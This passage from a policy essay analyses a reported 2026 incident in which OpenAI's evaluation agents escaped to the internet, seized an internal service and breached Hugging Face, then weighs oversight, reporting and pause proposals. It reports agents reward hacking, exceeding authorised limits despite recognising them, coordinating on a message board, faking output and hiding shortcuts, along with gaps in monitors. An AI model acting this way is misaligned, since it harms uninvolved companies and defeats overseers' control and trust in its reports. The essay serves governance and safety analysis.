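| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of the activity at about this time. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline. |
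| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement. |

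Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI did not yet know the system was its own when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised what had happened, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

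The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and data it offers to the public. The agents also got into OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

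OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

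The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. Since OpenAI's version did not check this, the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also halted training of its latest models for two weeks, according to the Chartered Governance Institute. OpenAI has since expanded the automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

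Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### IAPS's memo

In an IAPS memo, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the event a "clear warning shot". They consider it the first publicly verified case in which AI models, acting on their own, broke into the systems of a company uninvolved in the test. In November 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for espionage, but people directed that operation. Claude Mythos Preview had also escaped from a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then attack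 anyone. Covino and colleagues expect worse incidents as models become more capable while developers still struggle to control them.

The memo gives Congress two lists of questions. The first is about OpenAI: whether it noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, how long the agents were outside their intended environment, what data they took, and whether the company followed its own rules for reporting such events. OpenAI answered some of these in its August report. Hugging Face noticed the breach first, and 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

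The second list has questions for the whole industry about how often each company's internal models or agents acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of these events the company disclosed. This is probably the more useful list, because a single incident can't show whether such behaviour is rare. The answers would still depend on how hard each company had looked for these events.

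Members of Congress have asked similar questions. In an August letter, Rep. Casar's office used almost the same words as the memo to ask whether OpenAI uses the same models internally for other purposes. The similarity suggests that IAPS may have influenced the letter. A follow-up said that key questions remained unanswered even after OpenAI's technical report. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of withholding important details.

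As immediate steps, Covino and colleagues recommend extending the voluntary reviews under the June executive order to models that companies use internally. They also want a common standard for reporting the risks of those models and established procedures for reporting incidents to agencies that can assess them. Model and cloud companies would share information about attacks by AI agents through an exchange, and agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry verifiable identifiers.

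They also want federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to have access to the best AI models for defence. Hugging Face had reported that safeguards on commercial models hindered its response, and it used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Safeguards that can't distinguish investigators from attackers make defence harder, though wider access also gives criminals more accounts to steal.

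Most of these steps are voluntary or concern the government's own work. The strictest would require a safety case before high-stakes deployment. As a backup, the government could require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to defensive research.

### ARI's letter and blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) responded on 30 July with a letter to President Trump, written with the Alliance for Secure AI and signed by 15 people. The signatories asked for a government investigation, supported by independent auditors, into how the breach occurred and whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate. They hoped the findings would lead to rules on developers' internal capabilities, tests and incidents, and to proper evaluation before release.

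ARI's letter praised OpenAI for having "diligently reported" the incident. Four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July without recognising the wider danger. ARI's request for outside auditors looks better in hindsight than its praise, because the first public account left out the most important management failures.

ARI published its blueprint for a federal law 11 days after the letter. Rocco said in the press release that the recent incidents had "highlighted the gap in federal oversight". In the blueprint, ARI argues that federal rules must cover internal use because models can reach dangerous thresholds before their public release. ARI had asked in May for incident reports on unreleased models, so the July incident gave it a much better example for a position it already held.

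There is no known GovAI response to the incident, but GovAI's researchers had already proposed supervisors who could look into unannounced models.

### What the proposals would have done

None of these proposals was in force, so what follows about their likely effects is inference from the published record.

Incident reporting would mostly have documented the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it, well within the 72 hours that New York's law will allow. Covino and colleagues think the incident was probably too small to trigger the state laws, which they say would require little more than a summary anyway. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That reading may soon be challenged, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg,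 reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

A duty to report near misses might have done more. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours that agents had taken over an internal service on 5 July, officials would have known by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But they would have had to recognise the danger and act on it almost at once. OpenAI says even its leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

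Rules on internal use had a better chance of preventing the attack. Under the IAPS standard, OpenAI would have needed to show that the research model lacked the means, motive or opportunity to do serious harm. Agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and had sometimes earned rewards for it, which was evidence about motive. But OpenAI found this pattern only by searching its records after the attack, so a report written in June might well have missed it. The gap in monitoring was easier to find. OpenAI had concentrated its reasoning monitors on coding agents that its staff used, and a reviewer who asked about research tests could have learned how little the monitors covered them.

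OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so detecting it again is an easy test. Küsters objects that detecting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. IAPS has also proposed honeypots, decoys that no legitimate process should touch. The agents were searching for credentials and might well have used a fake one. That would have given a clearer alarm than unusual network traffic, though staff would still have had to stop the evaluation.

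Any such rule must define internal use broadly. The agents first reached the internet during training and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A company could argue that neither counts as "internal deployment", the term that both IAPS and ARI use, so a law should name training and testing explicitly.

Wijk and colleagues documented the incident as outside investigators. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report. In September Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The investigators' account is more favourable to OpenAI, which twice invited them back to see more data. But their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, which a regulator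 would most want to know about. They also say that some of their editing decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, which those with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about.

Evaluators already working inside the company could have helped earlier. In late May one OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not recognise its significance. An embedded evaluator might have made the connection and reported it to someone outside the team. More testing alone would not have helped, because the attack came from a test. McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) quotes no rule that would have protected Hugging Face, and warns that evaluations can transfer risk to outsiders who never agreed to take part. Laws that require dangerous-capability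 tests should therefore also set standards for containing those tests and for removing tasks that nobody can solve.

Export controls would not have affected the incident, because they do not stop an American company from running its own model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and export controls might limit who gains them.

An emergency order like the one in ARI's blueprint would probably have come too late. No official could have ordered a halt before 19 July without knowing about the agents, and by the next day OpenAI was stopping the evaluation itself. The same problem affects the Kill Switch Act, a House bill that, according to Rep. Lieu's office, would let federal authorities halt AI models. A stopping condition in OpenAI's own framework could have worked much earlier. If unauthorised internet access had automatically paused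 an evaluation until staff understood the cause, the activity in May or the alert on 27 June might have been enough to trigger a pause. Staff already had the power to stop the evaluation on 27 June, but no rule required them to do so.

### Evidence on alignment

The incident is also evidence about whether ordinary effort will be enough to solve alignment. OpenAI classes the agents' cheating as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by unintended means. The company has studied the problem for about ten years. It says that it has patched most of the examples it has seen, but that all current frontier language models show the behaviour. The patches have not removed the underlying tendency, and more capable models find more complicated ways to cheat.

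The agents did not simply misunderstand their instructions. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but still put the goal first. Training had apparently taught the models to recognise a limit but not to reliably respect it.

OpenAI has some evidence that it can change this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven. That would be a great improvement, but a single agent started the main message board, and developers may run many more agents in future.

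Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which testers had told models that they were in a simulation, and a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers can find and train against open recklessness more easily than hidden aims. But four cases are weak evidence of how often models conceal their conduct, and successful concealment would be missing from the sample. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and the four cases exclude one that UK government testers reported separately.

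OpenAI's agents faked output in over 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, mostly in small experiments that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because their target was the automatic scorer. This is better than a plot against their developers, but it offers limited comfort because people rely on the same kinds of records. A model that learns to fool a scoring program is learning something that could also fool a person.

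Automated research of the kind Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested may help with failures that developers can measure, such as cheating on tests, which testers can often count. But the researchers' experiments on small open models do not show that the methods would work on a frontier model during a long training run, or on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

Two months after the attack, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent these failures after July, so the result counts against the idea that a determined company can fix them quickly. They may still be fixable. OpenAI detected the problems before release,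 and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But that release does not show that OpenAI fixed them, because a model can pass alignment tests by behaving better or by becoming better at passing them.

Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning, and the model then took more of its shortcuts without mentioning them. This makes the second possibility more worrying, because it shows that an obvious remedy for cheating can destroy the evidence of it. Google did discover the change, and the result does not show that the model set out to deceive anyone. OpenAI now relies more heavily on reading its models' reasoning, so a similar mistake there could disable one of its main defences against another escape.

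These cases support limited optimism. Developers can often reduce a failure once they know how to measure it, but they may discover the failure only after it has harmed someone else. IAPS does not assume that ordinary effort will be enough. It warns in its memo that dangerous capabilities could outpace defences unless safety technology advances at least as fast, and it wants the government to push companies to invest more. ARI says in its letter that existing safeguards may be insufficient. Neither document addresses whether more research would solve alignment or only keep failures manageable.

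## Pausing, pacing and banning: the alternatives and where the three groups stand

If research can only keep alignment failures manageable, another option is to slow or stop AI development. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (broadly, AI that surpasses human intelligence). In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, had already drafted an agreement for an international halt.

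### What each proposal would stop

| | Pacing letter | Ban bill | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Nothing yet | Advanced AI development for now, and superintelligence for good | Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who would enforce it | Undecided | A new cabinet-level federal agency | A coalition led by the United States and China |
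| What would end it | Undecided | The pause ends once the agency has rules and a way to review models; the ban is permanent | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse, perhaps after decades |

The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted it the next day with 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by early August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. An early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers suggested that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

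Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The signatories' own statements vary more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down, while a colleague who also signed opposes stopping. The number of signatures therefore measures support for creating a way to slow or stop AI development, and nobody knows how many signatories would vote to use it.

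Nate Soares of MIRI complained that phrases such as "strengthen oversight" make the danger sound like one that ordinary methods can handle. thezvi thinks the vague wording was necessary to get so many people to sign. That is probably true, but the wording leaves open what would justify a slowdown and who would decide. The letter has some support in Congress, including from Representative Josh Gottheimer, according to his House office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

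The ban bill is much stricter. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is too loose because frontier models already match skilled people in much of programming and mathematics. A court might find that superintelligence is already on sale, and the new agency would then have to supervise its destruction. The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the higher standard of systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill.

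People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. The condition for ending the pause is easy to manipulate. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the agency's posts empty, and one that liked AI could end it within weeks by approving weak rules.

MIRI's plan sets more exact limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is a hundredth of the threshold in ARI's blueprint and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models and building specialised systems such as self-driving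 cars.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, they would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use to someone trying to break the rules. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient training and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If a country refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI projects.

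MIRI concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to sign an agreement to halt. It therefore proposes to start with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the first stage of its halt would look much like an incremental policy.

### The case for stopping early

MIRI's researchers want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If the halt came after a dangerous model had been trained, inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips worldwide.

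This is a good argument that stopping late would be far worse than stopping early. Whether governments should stop now is a separate question, and MIRI's publications differ in emphasis. Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits instead of waiting. Barnett agrees that the point of no return may be impossible to recognise, but focuses on cheap measures that would keep a later halt possible. His conclusion is close to the letter's. This uncertainty would have justified a halt at almost any time in the past few years, so the case for an immediate halt needs some evidence that the danger is near.

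The best candidate for such evidence is the growing automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for officials to follow. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers a scenario in which jumps as large as that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos happen every week or every day. No agency could write rules at that speed. But IFP reports conflicting evidence on whether progress has begun to accelerate. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The possibility of a jump is a stronger reason to have a plan ready than to halt development before there are clearer signs of one.

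Advocates of a halt also argue that tests may miss the danger. According to MIRI's *Our Work*, a list of its research, evaluations can help establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better prompting or more time. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter made a similar point about alignment, saying that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

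Unreliable tests also make a halt hard to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems in their field. But they also expect much harder problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, which a halt would prevent anyone from reaching. Researchers might then learn little about superintelligence from success with today's models. The paper's best answer is another of its conditions for lifting the restrictions, a single project that proceeds cautiously under global monitoring. It could raise capabilities in small steps and stop after each one. It would still need tests, but it would face no competitive pressure to interpret the results generously.

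Scher and colleagues start their argument about alignment by pointing out that developers still cannot stop simpler failures such as jailbreaks and reward hacking, and OpenAI's July incident has since provided a much better example. From such failures they infer that developers will not solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence before they build one. Whether developers do depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research, and AI now speeds up both. Companies hope to automate alignment research, as Anthropic has begun to do for failures that it can measure. MIRI replies that early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and that systems clever enough may not be safe to rely on.

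Automation also affects when a pause would be most useful. One commentator quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers he knew. If he is right, a six-month pause in 2027 would produce more safety research than one in 2023 would have. That favours a later pause, though the difficulty of controlling finished models favours an earlier one. The best time would be just before models become dangerous, but that point is very hard to identify.

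Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and they should be compared with the risk that would remain during a halt, from secret projects and from conflict over enforcement. But a halt that reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% would still be worth very large sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 will reasonably care more about those sacrifices.

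The lead lawmakers behind the three state laws on frontier AI safety now want more than their own incremental laws require. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing, and called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

### The case against

The most common objection is that rivals would keep developing AI. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, predicts in its statement *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. MIRI agrees that this objection applies to a pause in one country, and estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

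IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. If the new agency took two years to hire its staff and write its rules, Chinese developers might have 16 months to move ahead. They might need longer to catch up, because they learn partly from American models and use American chips. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls and other measures could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, just enough to cover the delay. But the bill would pause American development first, while seeking international agreements, so it relies on diplomacy that has barely begun. The objection that China could move ahead applies much less to MIRI's plan, which would bind both countries from the start, and to the letter, which asks only for preparation.

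Companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. A private agreement could also break antitrust law, as one of the letter's signatories warned, so the companies probably need the government to take part.

#### Verification

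Countries that distrust each other need a way to catch cheating on an agreement, and IFP describes several. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which gives clues about whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Automatic spot checks could rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results. A trusted AI inspector could examine secret files, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

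None of these techniques is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. Without them, governments would have to carry out large-scale inspections or close data centres. Barnett suggests, as a last resort, that countries disconnect their chips and let rivals confirm that the power is off. Countries could verify a halt this way today, but it would also shut down AI services that people already use. Better technology would mainly make a halt less disruptive and more selective.

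Finding the chips is a separate task. Location checks like those IAPS proposes would help with American chips, but governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10,000 chips about four months. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing that much equipment and electricity.

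Detecting a secret training run gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so after four years the same run would need only about 120 chips. IFP thinks the improvement may be at least tenfold a year, in which case a single chip would be enough by then. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as training, though it calls such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". Interviews might deter researchers in universities and companies, but a government that wanted a secret programme would coach its scientists or hide them. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking people would achieve little, so the plan is much easier to verify before research is fully automated.

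#### Stockpiles

A pause meant to prevent a sudden jump in progress could also cause one when it ended. By the same two estimates, if the ban bill stopped large training runs for two years but let research continue, developers would start again with methods 9 to 100 times as efficient. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers need some large runs to test their ideas, but it could still be high enough to cause a jump.

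MIRI's plan limits this problem by restricting research, but chips could still accumulate in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might be able to build superintelligence quickly if it abandoned the agreement. Destroying the chips would give other countries perhaps a decade's warning, but would also end the use of existing AI. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it begins, so a long public debate could make the ban harder to enforce.

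#### Lost benefits and misuse of power

ITIF argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A halt would delay these benefits, and the losses would grow the longer it lasted. If a treatment arrives ten years late, people it could have saved will have died. But much of AI's present value comes from existing models, which MIRI would leave in use. The disagreement is about what more capable general models would add, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. A halt of one or two years would be far easier to defend on these grounds than one of several decades.

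Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could misuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They reply that a company that built an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. Both dangers are serious, and a halt would partly replace one with the other by moving power from companies to governments. The council running MIRI's agreement would at first include only the United States and China. If either exempted its own military, the AI race would continue, but only among armed forces.

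### Two stops in 2026

Some AI work has already stopped, though never on the scale of these proposals. In June 2026 the government demanded export licences for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access. Nolan reports that the suspension lasted several weeks. The government needed no new law or agency for this, so officials can evidently act much faster than critics of regulation and advocates of a halt tend to assume. But the suspension affected the use of finished models and did not prevent anyone from training new ones. Nolan also writes that the administration restricted frontier models that summer "with few rules or transparency", which supports the worry about misuse of power.

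OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks after the July attack. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policies, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached that threshold.

Such a pledge is a written commitment to slow down under a certain condition, but it offers little protection if the company alone judges whether that condition has been met. The two-week halt is also a poor guide to what a general pause would achieve, because it applied to one company while its competitors could carry on.

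### Thresholds or institutions first

IFP's August 2026 report falls between carrying on as usual and stopping. It responds to the letter by defining "pacing" more precisely. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, improving safety or strengthening society's defences.

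Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for automated research when it crosses a threshold. It might move half of those chips to serving customers and to safety work. Its research would slow down, but the chips serving customers would earn money, so the change would cost the company less than a pause. IFP says research under such a scheme could still improve AI much faster than today, which would not satisfy people who think today's pace is already too fast.

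IFP does not recommend pacing yet. It proposes 23 preparatory measures and says that any measure adopted now should meet five criteria:

1. It applies only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless.
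4. It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

Research on verification meets all five criteria. IFP wants the government and industry to form a consortium that would test the technology and build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams would run small groups of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because a real cheat would have the same incentives. The ban bill fails the third criterion and, if it took effect before an international agreement, the fourth.

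The plan is weaker once a company crosses a threshold. IFP writes of "incentivizing" companies to move their resources, but the guidelines it requests from CAISI would not be binding, and none of its measures would let an official order the change. A company in a close race might ignore the guidelines. Companies could also easily switch their chips back, since chips that serve customers in the afternoon can run artificial researchers at night. Officials would need the verification technology that IFP wants to fund, and would have to set the thresholds correctly. GovAI's work on biological risk showed how hard that is, as models passed one threshold about five years before most experts expected.

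*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, argues more broadly for building institutions first. Winter and Bullock reason that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are clear will probably act too late. They want governments to hire experts, collect information and give agencies flexible legal powers before deciding how strictly to regulate. The paper claims that this would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

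Winter and Bullock reject moratoriums partly because strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight, and partly because a government that is unsure of the risks cannot know what to prohibit. The second is a fair criticism of the ban bill's loose definition. Both are weaker against MIRI's proposal for exact limits that would apply everywhere.

Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, while MIRI thinks the default outcome may be extinction. They would keep strict regulation in reserve until it is clearly needed, but MIRI doubts that this will become clear in time. IFP's thresholds partly address this doubt, because officials who have already agreed on a trigger have less to argue about when a company reaches it. Even a badly chosen threshold would force them to discuss whether strict regulation is needed. But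 capacity-building protects against a fast jump in AI capabilities only if it gives agencies the legal authority to act, as well as information and expertise.

### What the three groups have said about stopping

Of the three groups, ARI has the clearest record on stopping AI development. Its blueprint would let officials halt one developer's work in an emergency, and would stop work on a model during a dispute over a safeguard. These conditional, company-specific stops resemble IFP's thresholds more than the general pause in the ban bill, but unlike IFP's plan, they would have legal force. ARI also calls AI a field in which "America cannot afford to fall behind", which suggests it would worry about a pause that bound only American companies.

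ARI has not stated a position on the bill in the documents most likely to contain one. It published the blueprint three weeks before Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the blueprint does not mention the pacing letter. ARI's *In the News*, a list of its press coverage up to 10 September, includes its call for an investigation of OpenAI but nothing on the letter or the bill. This does not mean that ARI opposes the bill. ARI writes in the blueprint that "specific statutory language" will determine its position on any final proposal, and the sponsors had released only a summary.

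Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for wider incident reporting in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, his response to warnings from inside the industry. Wider reporting would give officials better information for deciding on a slowdown, but people who oppose a slowdown could support it too.

No statement by GovAI or IAPS on the letter, the bill or MIRI's agreement has come to light, though either group or its staff may well have made one. Their other work has some common ground with people who want the option to stop. At GovAI, Wills would let supervisors delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Alan Chan wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion with two people who signed the letter, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan evidently shares some of their concerns, but co-writing a paper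 with them does not mean that he or GovAI supports their request.

MIRI has responded more directly to GovAI's approach. Scher and colleagues list the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues among the alternatives to a halt, as an example of tight regulation and licensing. They reject such plans because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align advanced AI. This is a serious objection to licensing any superintelligence as safe, but a weaker one to letting a regulator refuse permission until someone learns how to align it.

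IAPS researchers have worked on some of the tools the letter requests, including ways to verify an international agreement. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, so this work would be useful to MIRI too. MIRI's paper lists Oscar Delaney, who has written for IAPS on internal AI systems, among the people who commented on a draft, with a note that those people do not necessarily endorse its views.

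IAPS also wants AI's abilities to keep growing, which is hard to reconcile with a halt lasting decades. The letter is compatible with that goal, since its signatories mostly share it and ask for a way to slow or stop development in case it goes wrong.
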